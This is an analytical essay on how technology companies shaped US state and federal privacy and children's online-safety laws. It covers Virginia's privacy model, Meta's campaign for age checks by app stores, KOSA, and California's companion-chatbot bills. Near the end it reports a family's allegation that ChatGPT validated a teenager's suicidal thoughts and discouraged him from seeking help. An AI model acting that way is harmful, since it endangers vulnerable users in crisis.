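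Marsden defends the law as a compromise. "Before this, consumers had nothing," he told Reuters. He told The Markup, a non-profit news organization that investigates technology, that the people most affected by the law had written it, but that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything." If he's right, the law displaced no other law or proposal in Virginia, and Virginians are somewhat better off with it.

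No strict bill threatened in Virginia, so a company with the preferences in Amazon's 2018 document had no reason to want the state's privacy bill. Amazon may have changed its mind and come to value a clear rule. It told Reuters that it supported the bill because it gave businesses certainty while protecting consumers. Alternatively, the threat may have come from other states. California had just strengthened its law and other states were choosing which model to follow, so a second model would be worth having even if Virginia itself posed no danger. A former Amazon policy employee said that the company had moved from blocking bills to drafting favourable ones and getting them passed in friendly legislatures. That fits the second explanation, but a company that sincerely wanted the Virginia rules everywhere would do the same.

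### The two laws compared

The table compares the Virginia law with California's after Proposition 24. It draws mainly on a January 2025 scorecard of state laws by EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, two groups that campaign for stronger privacy laws.

| Provision | California after 2020 | Virginia in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Only for purposes consumers would expect or have agreed to | Anything the company discloses in its privacy policy |
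| Selling data | Allowed until the person opts out, which one browser setting can do for every site | Allowed until the person opts out, one company at a time |
| Sensitive data | People can limit its use | Company generally needs opt-in consent |
| Exemptions | Only for data that other privacy laws cover | Many companies, including large ones |
| Detailed regulations | Privacy agency can write them | No one has authority to write them |
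| Enforcement | Attorney general and privacy agency | Attorney general |
| Right to sue | Data breaches only | None |
| Later changes | Legislature may not weaken the law | Legislature may weaken it |

The two laws give people many of the same rights. Both let them see and delete their data, and both allow companies to sell most data until someone objects. The laws differ in how much work it takes to use those rights. To stop the sale of their data, a Californian can change one browser setting, while a Virginian has to find and contact each company that holds it, which could mean hundreds of separate requests.

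Virginia's law also included an exemption that let technology companies collect and analyse smart-speaker recordings without consent, which is useful to Amazon, the maker of Alexa. California's protections are no better on this point. Assemblyman Jordan Cunningham tried from 2019 to require consent before companies collect or share such recordings, and his bill passed the Assembly 63–0 in 2021. He withdrew it after the chair of a Senate committee, who had discussed it with Amazon's lobbyist, told him it would have a better chance the following year.

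### How far the model spread

In April 2021, a few weeks after Virginia's law passed, The Markup published the first broad count of similar bills. Its reporter Todd Feathers reviewed legislation, committee testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states. *New Privacy Laws Are Coming, but They May Not Be Privacy-Friendly* (2021) reports that 14 of the 20 state bills then under consideration used the same framework as Virginia's law or were weaker.

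That number rests on a broad definition. The Markup counted any bill that required people to opt out of tracking and gave them no right to sue, or that did not address these points. A legislator who had never heard of the Virginia law could easily have written such a bill. Others then repeated the number without the definition, and KPBS's *States fight over how our data is tracked* (2021) described all 14 bills as based on the Virginia framework. The count shows that weak bills were common, but showing that companies were behind them requires other evidence.

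In January 2021, North Dakota legislators introduced a stricter bill that required opt-in consent and let people sue. Only companies and industry groups came to its public hearing, and all of them opposed it without offering a substitute. The bill then failed by 75 votes to 19. Feathers (2021), in *Privacy Wars*, found that Apple and Google had registered lobbyists in North Dakota for the first time since the state began publishing such records in 2016.

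A year later, Feathers and Ng (2022), in *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, extended the review to all 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that represented five large technology companies and two of their trade groups while those legislatures were at work. The count probably misses some lobbyists, since several states had no current records, but it may also include some who didn't work on privacy, because many states don't require lobbyists to name the bills they work on. Feathers and Ng say that no one can quantify how much this lobbying shaped the laws.

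Senator Kirk Cullimore of Utah said in an interview that his bill began with a call in late 2019 from a constituent, a lawyer for technology companies in California. The lawyer's clients found California's law burdensome. He suggested that Utah pass a simpler one first, and sent some wording. Cullimore introduced it, and a later version became law in 2022. Anton van Seventer, who helped him present that version, was a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. At the hearing, van Seventer said he hoped other states and eventually Congress would adopt Utah's model.

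Zeng and colleagues studied seven states in more depth. They watched recordings of hearings and compared lobbying records from before and after a privacy bill appeared. They chose states that illustrate the industry's tactics, so their study can't show how typical those tactics are. Utah doesn't publish lobbying spending, and most other states' totals mix privacy with everything else a company lobbied on. Maine's figures are the most useful because the state makes lobbyists name the bills they lobby on.

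Maine is also the study's clearest case of two rival bills. In 2024, Representative Maggie O'Neil's strict bill limited companies to collecting the data they needed and let people sue. Senator Lisa Keim's milder bill was based on the Virginia and Connecticut laws, and a Meta lobbyist had worked with her on the first draft. O'Neil's bill attracted 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. After more than 30 hours of committee work, it advanced without the right to sue and passed the House, but narrowly failed in the Senate. Keim's bill also failed. This outcome was a failure for any company that wanted a modest privacy law in Maine, but the best possible result for one that preferred no law and had given up little by supporting the milder bill.

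Kentucky is a closer example of a weak law taking the place of a strict one. Senator Whitney Westerfield ran a strict bill for several years, and it passed the state Senate in 2023. He says that the Chamber of Commerce was meanwhile "poisoning the well" in the House. In 2024 Kentucky enacted a law on the Virginia model. Westerfield later testified that his colleagues had all told him to follow Virginia, and that "no one could explain why Virginia was the model." No one knows whether the House would ever have passed the strict bill.

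Connecticut's privacy legislation became weaker over three years. Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff introduced a bill with a right to sue in 2020, but it failed, as did a revised version in 2021. The law that passed in 2022 had no right to sue, and its sponsor, James Maroney, acknowledged working out the compromise in conversation with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition. Consumer Reports also backed the law, but only to prevent something weaker from passing. Advocates, too, can evidently endorse a bill for strategic reasons, and it would be hard to distinguish such an endorsement here from enthusiastic support.

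### What the scorecard measures

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded 19 state laws out of 100 points. They gave up to 22 points for enforcement and the power to write regulations, 14 for a private right of action, and 14 for data minimization, which limits data collection to what a service needs. The remaining points covered areas such as definitions, profiling, discrimination and deceptive design. States could earn extra points for provisions such as an independent privacy agency.

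No state got an A, and nine failed: Rhode Island, Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Indiana, Virginia, Utah, Tennessee and Iowa. (The groups' own press release, EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), gives the number as eight.) California scored highest with 69 points, followed by Maryland with 52. Virginia got 11 and Iowa 4.

The criteria reflect what the two groups campaign for, and someone who thinks private lawsuits do more harm than good would reject some of them. But even without the points for a right to sue, Virginia's law gets only 11 of the remaining 86. The groups also gave no points for requiring consent to collect sensitive data, the only requirement in the table on which Virginia is stricter than California. If they had given Virginia four points for it, as many as they offer for a stricter limit on sensitive data, it would have 15 and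 still fail. Virginia's low grade therefore doesn't depend on these two choices, though the exact ranking of the states in the middle might.

A low score means a law is weak by these criteria, but it doesn't establish who made it weak or whether the state could have passed anything better.

### The case for a common model

The industry's main argument for the Virginia model is that companies need similar rules in every state. TechNet told Minnesota legislators in 2024 that each new concept or definition could confuse consumers and significantly raise the cost of compliance. In Maine, Kingman argued that a template already covered nearly a quarter of the US population and that a very different law would isolate the state's economy. This argument gets stronger with every state that adopts the model, regardless of why the first states chose it.

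Companies have also defended individual provisions. Amazon told Reuters it opposed a right to sue because attorneys general should handle such complaints. Google and Facebook told Feathers and Ng that belonging to a trade group didn't mean agreeing with all of its positions. Some support came from businesses with less at stake in online tracking. The head of Utah's retail association said he wouldn't normally speak in favour of more regulation, but he praised the state's bill for balancing consumer rights with business interests.

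An episode in Montana makes the argument for uniformity harder to accept at face value. Connecticut's law is a little stronger than Virginia's, mainly because companies must honour a browser setting that opts people out everywhere. When Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, was preparing a bill in Montana, a lobbyist whom Zeng and colleagues identify as Kingman told him that the Connecticut model was too hard for companies to comply with and that he should stay closer to Virginia's. The same lobbyist told legislators in Maryland, a Democratic state, that the industry would be happy with the Connecticut model.

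His advice seems to have been an attempt to get the weakest law that each legislature would accept. If uniformity were the main concern, he would have recommended the same text in both states, and he would have opposed the browser setting in both if it were unworkable. Zolnikov reached much the same conclusion and strengthened his bill, which passed in 2023.

### Whether the weak laws stayed weak

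Maryland's legislators began with a text much like Connecticut's and made it considerably stricter. Their 2024 law lets companies collect only data reasonably necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested. It bans the sale of sensitive data and targeted advertising to anyone under 18. Sara Love, who sponsored the bill, said the State Privacy and Security Coalition had returned it with edits throughout and told her, in effect, "We are redlining your bill to be Virginia or Delaware." She said the pressure made her and her colleagues more determined.

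Advocates now deliberately use the milder model as a starting point for stronger laws. EPIC and Consumer Reports have published a model bill that adds stricter provisions to Connecticut's law. A legislator can answer the argument for uniformity by pointing out that most of the bill's text is the same as Connecticut's.

Several states have also strengthened their existing laws. In 2023, a year after passing its law, Connecticut added protections for health data and for minors, including a ban on targeted advertising to minors. Nine states, including Connecticut again, amended their privacy laws in 2025. That June, Oregon banned the sale of precise location data, which EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) lists as a success story. Montana made a small improvement in its original law by having companies' right to cure violations expire after 18 months.

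Washington State never passed its comprehensive privacy bill, but in 2023 it enacted a law on consumer health data that lets people sue. Legislators had argued for years over a right to sue that covered all personal data. The right was apparently easier to accept in a narrower law.

Vermont's legislature passed a strict privacy bill in 2024, with a private right of action and a limit on data collection. The House vote was unanimous. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill, the House voted to override him, and the Senate fell a few votes short. Vermont did not enact a privacy law until 2026.

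There is little sign that passing a weak privacy law stops a state from strengthening it later. Connecticut revisited its law within a year, and according to Zeng and colleagues, no state passed an industry-written privacy bill in 2025. But most amendments have left the basic structure of these laws unchanged. A state can ban the sale of location data, for example, which is a real improvement, and still let only the attorney general enforce the law. Amendments have rarely added the two provisions that companies have fought hardest, a broad right to sue and a strict limit on data collection. Maryland included its limit on collection in its original law, and no state has a comprehensive privacy law with a broad right to sue.

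It's also hard to say what these states would have done without the weak laws. Connecticut might have eventually passed Duff's original bill, or it might still have nothing, like Maine after its 2024 session. States that waited did not consistently do better. In 2024, Maryland passed a strong law, but Kentucky, Nebraska and Rhode Island passed failing ones.

### Federal bills that would override the states

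States could strengthen their laws only because no federal law stopped them. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports told Feathers and Ng that many companies had at first hoped for a federal law that would pre-empt all the state ones, and began to promote weak state bills more actively when Congress didn't act. Feathers reported in 2021 that experts saw the state bills as another way to get such a federal law, since Congress might copy the Virginia model if enough states adopted it, and so override California's law.

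Amazon says it would prefer one national law to a patchwork of state laws. When Reuters asked which federal privacy bill it had supported, the company did not name one and instead offered three public statements by its executives. Reuters found that in those statements the executives had either opposed a federal law, objected to provisions of existing state laws, or argued for measures that consumer advocates opposed. A company can sincerely want a national law and dislike every bill so far, but Amazon's general support had never committed it to any particular text.

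The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, the bill that came closest to passing, had substantial protections. It limited the data companies could collect, prohibited discriminatory uses of it and let people sue. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it went no further. It would have been a large improvement for Virginians, even though it would have prevented their state from passing stricter rules. Californians had more reason to hesitate about losing that power, because their voters had just used it in 2020.

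Members of both parties introduced a similar bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, in 2024, but it stalled before any committee could vote on it. EPIC and U.S. PIRG attribute this to disagreement over its anti-discrimination provisions. Zeng and colleagues point to disagreements over enforcement, pre-emption and the scope of individual rights, which they say industry lobbying made worse. Also in 2024, legislators in Massachusetts and Illinois based strong state bills on the failed 2022 federal bill, which made it a rival to the Virginia model.

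House Republicans have since set up a working group on privacy, and Congress has begun to draft another comprehensive bill. Issue One's *How Big Tech's Lobbying Blitzes Captured State Privacy Laws* warns that lawmakers will look to the states for a model, and that most state laws will resemble Virginia's. A federal law based on Virginia's would help people in states without a privacy law, but if it overrode stronger state laws, it would cancel Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Oregon's ban on selling precise location data.

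## Children's online safety: Meta, age checks by app stores and the Kids Online Safety Act

Large technology companies mostly wanted the same privacy laws, but they split on children's online safety because the two main kinds of rule assign the work to different companies.

### A duty of care and a check at the app store

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill by Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, would place a duty of care on social media platforms, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They would have to take care in using features such as infinite scrolling, notifications and appearance-altering filters, to prevent harms to minors such as compulsive use and eating disorders. The duty would apply to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and to competitors such as TikTok and YouTube. The duty is open-ended because a platform can't be sure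 in advance which designs a court would accept as reasonable.

The other kind of rule requires the app store to check the age of every account holder and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. The store must then send the app an "age signal", which places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. States usually call such a law an App Store Accountability Act. Apple and Google, which run the two largest stores, have to do most of the work.

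Suppose a 14-year-old wants to install Instagram. If the law makes platforms check ages, Meta has to find out how old she is, perhaps from an identity document or a face scan, and risks a penalty if it gets this wrong. If app stores have to check instead, Apple or Google does that work, carries most of the risk, and passes the result to Meta.

App developers must still give their apps age ratings, use the signals they receive and tell the store about significant changes, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Louisiana eased developers' obligations in a 2026 amendment. Developers there can generally rely on the store's signal for a user's age, and they don't have to confirm for themselves that a parent consented.

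Legislators can require both age checks by app stores and a duty of care for platforms. Even if a store checks a child's age correctly and gets a parent's consent, Instagram may still keep her scrolling until two in the morning. An age signal from the store could make a duty of care easier to enforce, because a platform that receives one can't easily claim it didn't know the user was a minor. An app-store law is therefore a substitute rule only if passing it makes legislators less likely to regulate the platforms.

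### Meta's campaign in the states

In November 2023, a few weeks after dozens of states sued it over harm to young users, Meta called for a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval when anyone under 16 downloads an app. Congress didn't pass one, and Meta took the idea to state legislatures.

In 2024, Louisiana state Representative Kim Carver proposed a bill to stop social media companies from targeting advertisements at children. A Meta lobbyist brought him wording on age checks by app stores, and he added it. Apple responded by hiring several lobbyists. "It went from zero to 60 instantly," Carver said in Pluribus News' *Meta lobbies for app store age verification laws*. The House passed the bill unanimously, but the Senate wanted the app-store wording removed, and Carver gave way.

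As in Virginia, a company had supplied the text, but Meta's wording added to the bill rather than replacing its limit on advertising. A skeptic could argue that the addition gave a powerful new opponent to a bill Meta had reason to dislike. Carver's statements don't settle whether Meta wanted the app-store rule or the opposition it would bring. Meta's later conduct suggests it wanted the rule, because it kept asking for one where no advertising bill was at stake. That autumn it suggested wording to legislators in South Dakota and sent its global director for youth safety policy, Nicole Lopez, to testify there. She told them the idea was "not just passing the buck to Apple and Google".

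Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 requiring app stores to check users' ages. Meta lobbied for the Utah and Louisiana laws, and legislators in 20 states introduced similar proposals with its backing, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025). The laws cover everyone under 18, while Meta had first proposed a rule for those under 16. Joel Thayer, who runs the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, and once worked for a group that Apple funds, had drafted a model bill that used the higher age. His institute doesn't disclose its donors.

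Utah's law also lets individuals sue. In Washington State, a right to sue turned the trade group TechNet against a privacy bill it had just praised. Meta lobbied for Utah's law anyway, probably because the law puts most of its duties on app stores.

The Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups, led the public campaign for these laws. Its director, Casey Stefanski, says it includes more than 100 organizations and child safety advocates. Three unnamed people familiar with its funding told reporters that Meta was helping to pay for it. Neither the alliance nor Meta directly answered questions about the funding, although Meta said the two had collaborated. The report is credible, but nobody has confirmed it on the record, and the amount is unknown. Meta's money would not make the members' views insincere, since many of them would want age checks whoever paid for the campaign.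 Still, a legislator who hears from the alliance would want to know whether an affected company is funding it.

Meta lost some goodwill in its own industry by supporting age checks by app stores. In 2024 it left the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Apple and Google as members. It also tried and failed to stop another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), from opposing bills that Meta supported. In April 2025 it started a coalition with Spotify and Match Group to challenge the two app store companies. Meta nevertheless remained a member of CCIA and NetChoice, which have both challenged age-verification laws in court, including some that Meta supports. In the privacy fights, trade groups often opposed bills while their members stayed quiet or sounded friendly. That could be happening here too, but Meta's attempt to change CCIA's position makes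 it more likely that the two really disagree.

Meta would probably have wanted an app-store law even if it faced no stricter rule, because the law imposes costs on its competitors Apple and Google and spares Meta from having to check users' ages itself. By that test, its support is genuine, though also self-interested.

It's harder to find a state where the app-store law displaced a rule on platforms. In Louisiana in 2024, the app-store provision was dropped instead. Between 2024 and mid-2025, at least eight states passed laws requiring social media platforms to verify ages themselves, which Meta was trying to avoid. The companies' quarrel may even have helped legislators. "When big tech acts as a monolith, that's when things die," Thayer said.

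### What Apple and Google backed instead

Apple and Google sent dozens of lobbyists to states considering rules for platforms, to argue that Meta was avoiding its responsibilities. Meta compares an app store to a liquor store that checks its customers' identification, while Apple replies that the app store is the mall and Meta is the liquor store.

The App Association, a developers' group that receives money from Apple, ran advertisements in Texas, Alabama, Louisiana and Ohio claiming that pornography companies were behind the app-store bills. The adult industry's main lobby said it wasn't pushing for them, and app stores mostly ban pornography. When House negotiators left a federal app-store bill out of a larger package in June 2026, the association's president, Morgan Reed (2026), welcomed their "abandonment of Meta's damaging App Store Accountability Act". He spoke for small developers,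 who have their own reason to object because the laws apply to weather apps and games as well as to social media. Apple's funding and the small developers' costs are both reasons to oppose the bills, just as Meta's money and the advocates' beliefs are both reasons to support them.

Google published a competing proposal in March 2025. Ghanem (2025), in *Google’s legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online*, wrote that app stores should send age signals only to developers whose apps may be risky for minors, and only with permission from the user or a parent. The developer would then decide what protections to apply and would be responsible for them. The proposal would also ban personalized advertising to anyone under 18, which Google says it has long disallowed on its own services. The ban would therefore cost Google little and could cost Meta much more. But Google also owns YouTube,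 so it would carry some of the duties its proposal assigns to developers.

Apple, Microsoft, X, Snap and Pinterest also support KOSA, according to *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026), a statement by Fight for the Future, which opposes the bill. Apple has no large social network, so a duty of care on social media would affect it little. Its support for KOSA deserves the same scrutiny as Meta's support for app-store checks, because each company has endorsed a demanding rule that mainly binds the other. Snap's and Pinterest's support is harder to explain this way, because the duty of care would apply to them.

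California passed a version that Google and Meta could both support. AB 1043, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires the operating system to ask for a user's age or birth date when someone sets up a device or account. Apps can then request a signal that places the user in one of the same four age groups. The law doesn't require users to prove their age or parents to approve each download. It treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, so the developer can't ignore it.

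AB 1043 requires much less of Apple and Google than Utah's law does, and it involves collecting less personal information. It is also easier to get around, since a child who sets up her own tablet can enter an earlier birth year. The law is partly a fair compromise between opponents and partly just easy for both to accept. It places little burden on the stores, but it takes away a defence that platforms have relied on, that they did not know which users were children.

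### The merits of checking ages at the store

Meta's main argument for app-store checks is that one check is better than dozens. A teenager may use many apps, and if each has to verify her age, her parents must repeat the process every time and each company ends up with sensitive information about her. Parents already give Apple and Google a child's age when they set up the child's phone, and the store can share an age group with apps without sharing a document. Meta says 80% of American parents prefer this approach. It commissioned at least one of the polls it has cited, but the result isn't surprising, since most parents would choose one set of controls over many.

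Privacy critics object that the signal goes to too many companies. Ghanem pointed out that Utah's law would tell millions of developers which users are children, without restricting what they did with the information, and that a weather app doesn't need that information. States have since addressed part of this objection. Texas requires developers to delete age and consent data immediately after use, and Utah's 2026 amendments prohibit them from using it for any commercial purpose other than complying with the law or enforcing safety features. These limits don't help adults, who must also verify their ages to keep using the store.

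App-store checks also miss some of what children do online. A child can bypass them by opening many social media sites in a browser, and they don't change how an app behaves after a parent approves it. Lopez conceded part of this when she told South Dakota legislators that the idea wasn't a "silver bullet" but a good place to start. Someone concerned mainly about strangers contacting 11-year-olds may find the checks useful, but the duty of care matters far more if the worry is compulsive use at 15.

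The free-speech objection has gone furthest in court. In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter or buy anything. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that the law would probably fail it.

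The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit disagreed in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The judges reasoned that downloading even a free app is a commercial transaction, because users accept terms of service and provide their data in exchange. On that view, the state needs only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children's safety and data, and the law probably meets that test. The judges added that Pitman should not have barred Texas from enforcing the law against anyone when only a few parties had sued.

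This order decided only whether Texas could enforce the law during the appeal, so the judges could still change their minds. One of the three agreed only with the result. The bookstore comparison also still has some force, since an app may be a newspaper or a library, and the law requires the same check for it. *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, without giving reasons. The appeals court had scheduled a hearing for early August.

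The dates and enforcement rules now differ a good deal between states. The table includes California's milder law for comparison.

| State | Takes effect | Enforcement and other terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | In force since 28 May 2026, during the appeal | Attorney general, and some private suits through a consumer protection law |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Mostly follows Louisiana's law; attorney general can write rules on how stores check ages |
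| California (AB 1043) | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; users state their age without proof |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Private suits only |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general only |

Utah originally gave its attorney general a role too, but removed it in 2026. The law's challengers then dropped their court case because no state official was left to sue. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), in *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), describes how this uncertainty puts companies at risk whether or not they act. They may be liable if they wait and a law survives, but if they build the systems now and a court strikes the law down, they will have wasted money that could have gone to other safety work.

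### The White House package and Meta's change of position

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but died in the House. Meta helped derail the bill and kept opposing it after its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other technology company, though that total covers all the issues it lobbied on.

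In June 2026 the White House offered to support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill about AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, if Congress blocked state regulation of AI for three years (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Blackburn led the work on the text. On 16 June, Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA.

The other parts of the package help to explain why. Meta had lobbied for both pre-emption of state AI laws and age checks by app stores. The checks would also have made KOSA cheaper for Meta to follow, because the bill's duties apply to users whom a platform knows to be minors, and the stores would have supplied that knowledge. Meta might therefore oppose KOSA alone but accept the whole package if the other parts were worth more to it than KOSA would cost. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Axios that Meta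 would accept the duty "if they get their pound of flesh in return."

Days later, Reuters reported that Meta had asked for KOSA to protect online companies from "all claims" under state law for losses related to the safety or privacy of minors online (*Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Reuters had reviewed the proposed wording, and one unnamed source said Meta had offered to drop its opposition to the bill in exchange for this protection. At the time, Meta was facing thousands of lawsuits from young users and their families, and it and YouTube had just lost the first trial, with combined damages of $6 million.

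Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway didn't deny the lobbying. She said the provision "does not extinguish existing lawsuits, nor does it represent blanket immunity", and that it would replace a patchwork of state laws with one national standard. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, said it would end every case still pending when the law took effect. Trial lawyers have a financial interest in these cases too, but the phrase "all claims" is hard to reconcile with Otway's description. Blackburn's office said it had not seen the wording and "would never consider it."

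This request comes closer to substitution than anything Meta did in the states. KOSA would add a federal duty to companies' existing liability under state law. With the immunity clause, the federal duty would replace that liability, so a bill that looks strict could reduce Meta's legal exposure. The clause was not adopted, and it can't show how Meta would have acted without it.

The change in June also has a more innocent explanation. Lawsuits were already pushing Meta to alter its products, so KOSA would have required less additional work than it would have in 2024. Once a company has to make expensive changes, it has good reason to want its competitors to make them too. A Meta official argued in August that a legislature could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules". The timing fits both explanations, and Meta could easily have had both motives. How Meta acts on KOSA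 as a separate bill, with no AI pre-emption or immunity attached, would be better evidence of its motives than its support for the package.

### The House removes the duty of care

Meanwhile the House was writing its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. It combined provisions from 14 proposals, including much of KOSA, but left out the duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have "reasonable" policies against specific dangers such as sexual abuse, violence and the sale of drugs. Anxiety, depression and compulsive use, which the Senate bill's duty of care covers, are harder to address through such policies because they may come from a platform's design.

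An early version of the KIDS Act advanced from committee in March 2026 on a party-line vote of 28 to 24. The same committee had approved a separate federal app-store bill the day before by 26 to 23, according to Fortune (2026). A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general then opposed the early KIDS Act because it lacked a duty of care and pre-empted state laws. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, attributes the bill to industry in the title of *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act*, but proving this would require evidence like Senator Marsden's account of who handed him Virginia's privacy bill.

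Negotiators from both parties revised the bill in June, adding privacy protections for children and teenagers, softening the pre-emption clause and leaving out the app-store bill. The Nexus of Privacy, a blog that opposes both chambers' bills, describes the clause in *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* as now setting a floor. The House passed the revised bill on 29 June by 267 to 117.

*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Blumenthal had already warned that lobbyists would exploit confusion between two bills that both contained something called the Kids Online Safety Act. If lobbyists used that confusion to weaken support for the duty in the Senate bill, the House bill would be a substitute rule.

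The House drafters also left out the duty of care because they doubted it would survive in court. Opponents could argue that platforms would remove lawful speech about depression or eating disorders to avoid liability, and civil liberties groups with no stake in Meta's profits also make this argument. A legislator who wants to protect children might reasonably prefer the weaker text, because a stricter law would not help them if a court blocked it. But the House version may not avoid the problem. Jenna Leventoff of the ACLU thinks it would lead to much less removal of speech, but that officials could still enforce it somewhat like the Senate's duty of care.

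EFF objects to the House bill for a different reason. Parts of the bill apply when a service "knows or should have known" that a user is a minor, so EFF expects services to check everyone's age to be safe, even though the KOSA part says it doesn't require age verification. If EFF is right, Meta and the app stores will again argue over who should do the checking, although the bill mentions neither of them.

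### The settlement of August 2026

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved its version of KOSA, which includes the duty of care. Three weeks later Meta settled with the states that had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children.

News reports give different figures for the deal. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) gives a maximum of $18 billion and lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories. Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general, which matches if four territories joined. Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* puts the deal at $17.1 billion and 29 states. The lower numbers probably cover only part of the agreement, perhaps the states that were suing together in federal court. About $5.3 billion of the maximum depends on whether TikTok, Snap and YouTube limit teenagers' use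 and reach their own settlements. Meta would owe the rest, at most $12.7 billion, regardless of what those companies do.

In the settlement, Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers across its platforms. Push notifications stop between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and from midnight to 6 a.m. teenagers can open only their messages and settings. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalized. Meta must find out which of its users are under 13 or under 18, and an outside party will test its methods every year. Meta had argued for almost three years that app stores should check users' ages, but the settlement makes Meta do a large share of that work itself.

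The settlement contains no duty of care. A Meta official told reporters that it was "designed to lead us to basically the same place" as KOSA. On some features it goes further, because a two-hour limit is a definite requirement, while a duty of care lets a platform argue about what is reasonable. But the settlement's list of requirements is written for existing features, and most of it would not apply if Meta invented a new way to hold teenagers' attention, whereas a duty of care would. The terms also last only ten years and bind only Meta, and they needed a federal court's approval.

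Like a voluntary programme, a settlement can reduce the demand for a law, but members of Congress have so far used this one to argue for legislation. Blackburn and Blumenthal called for KOSA to pass before the end of the year. Representative Erin Houchin, who was promoting a House bill on parental consent for data collection, said that a settlement "binds one defendant, but it sets no standard for an industry", according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026). The experiments on voluntary programmes give some reason to expect this response, because support for regulation fell much less when only part of an industry took part. The condition attached to the $5.3 billion also gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

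As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted either bill. Supporters of KOSA tried and failed in 2022 and 2024 to attach it to year-end legislation that Congress had to pass.

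## Chatbots for children in California, 2025 and 2026

While Congress debated social media, California's legislature took up chatbots. State law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that responds like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Replika and Character.AI, which let users customize an artificial friend or partner, fit this definition, and legislative staff think general assistants such as ChatGPT can too. Several families have sued chatbot companies after teenagers harmed themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

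### Two bills and one veto

The California legislature passed two bills on chatbots and children in 2025. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 requires companies to maintain a protocol that prevents chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users in crisis to a hotline. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

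AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, explains that AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity, or having sexually explicit conversations with a child. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, could have sued.

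A company that has the protocol and shows the reminders meets most of SB 243's requirements, even if its chatbot occasionally produces something dangerous. AB 1064 would have required the company to rule out such responses in advance. Because language models are unpredictable, few companies could have been confident of doing so, and some would probably have excluded minors instead.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064, and more than two dozen organizations supported it. In a floor alert from CCIA (2025), trade groups objected that the bill's definitions were vague, that it would put privacy at risk, and that minors have a constitutional right to receive information. At that stage the bill also covered other AI systems, such as those that assess children's emotional state. In August the groups wrote that amendments had "generally" improved the text, but they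 remained opposed. The Senate then narrowed the bill to companion chatbots and removed provisions that had drawn opposition, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). TechNet and the Civil Justice Association of California still opposed it. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had also worked against the bill.

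SB 243 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. Early versions required independent audits, and TechNet later wrote that legislators removed this requirement after companies explained the cost and the risk of disclosing proprietary information.

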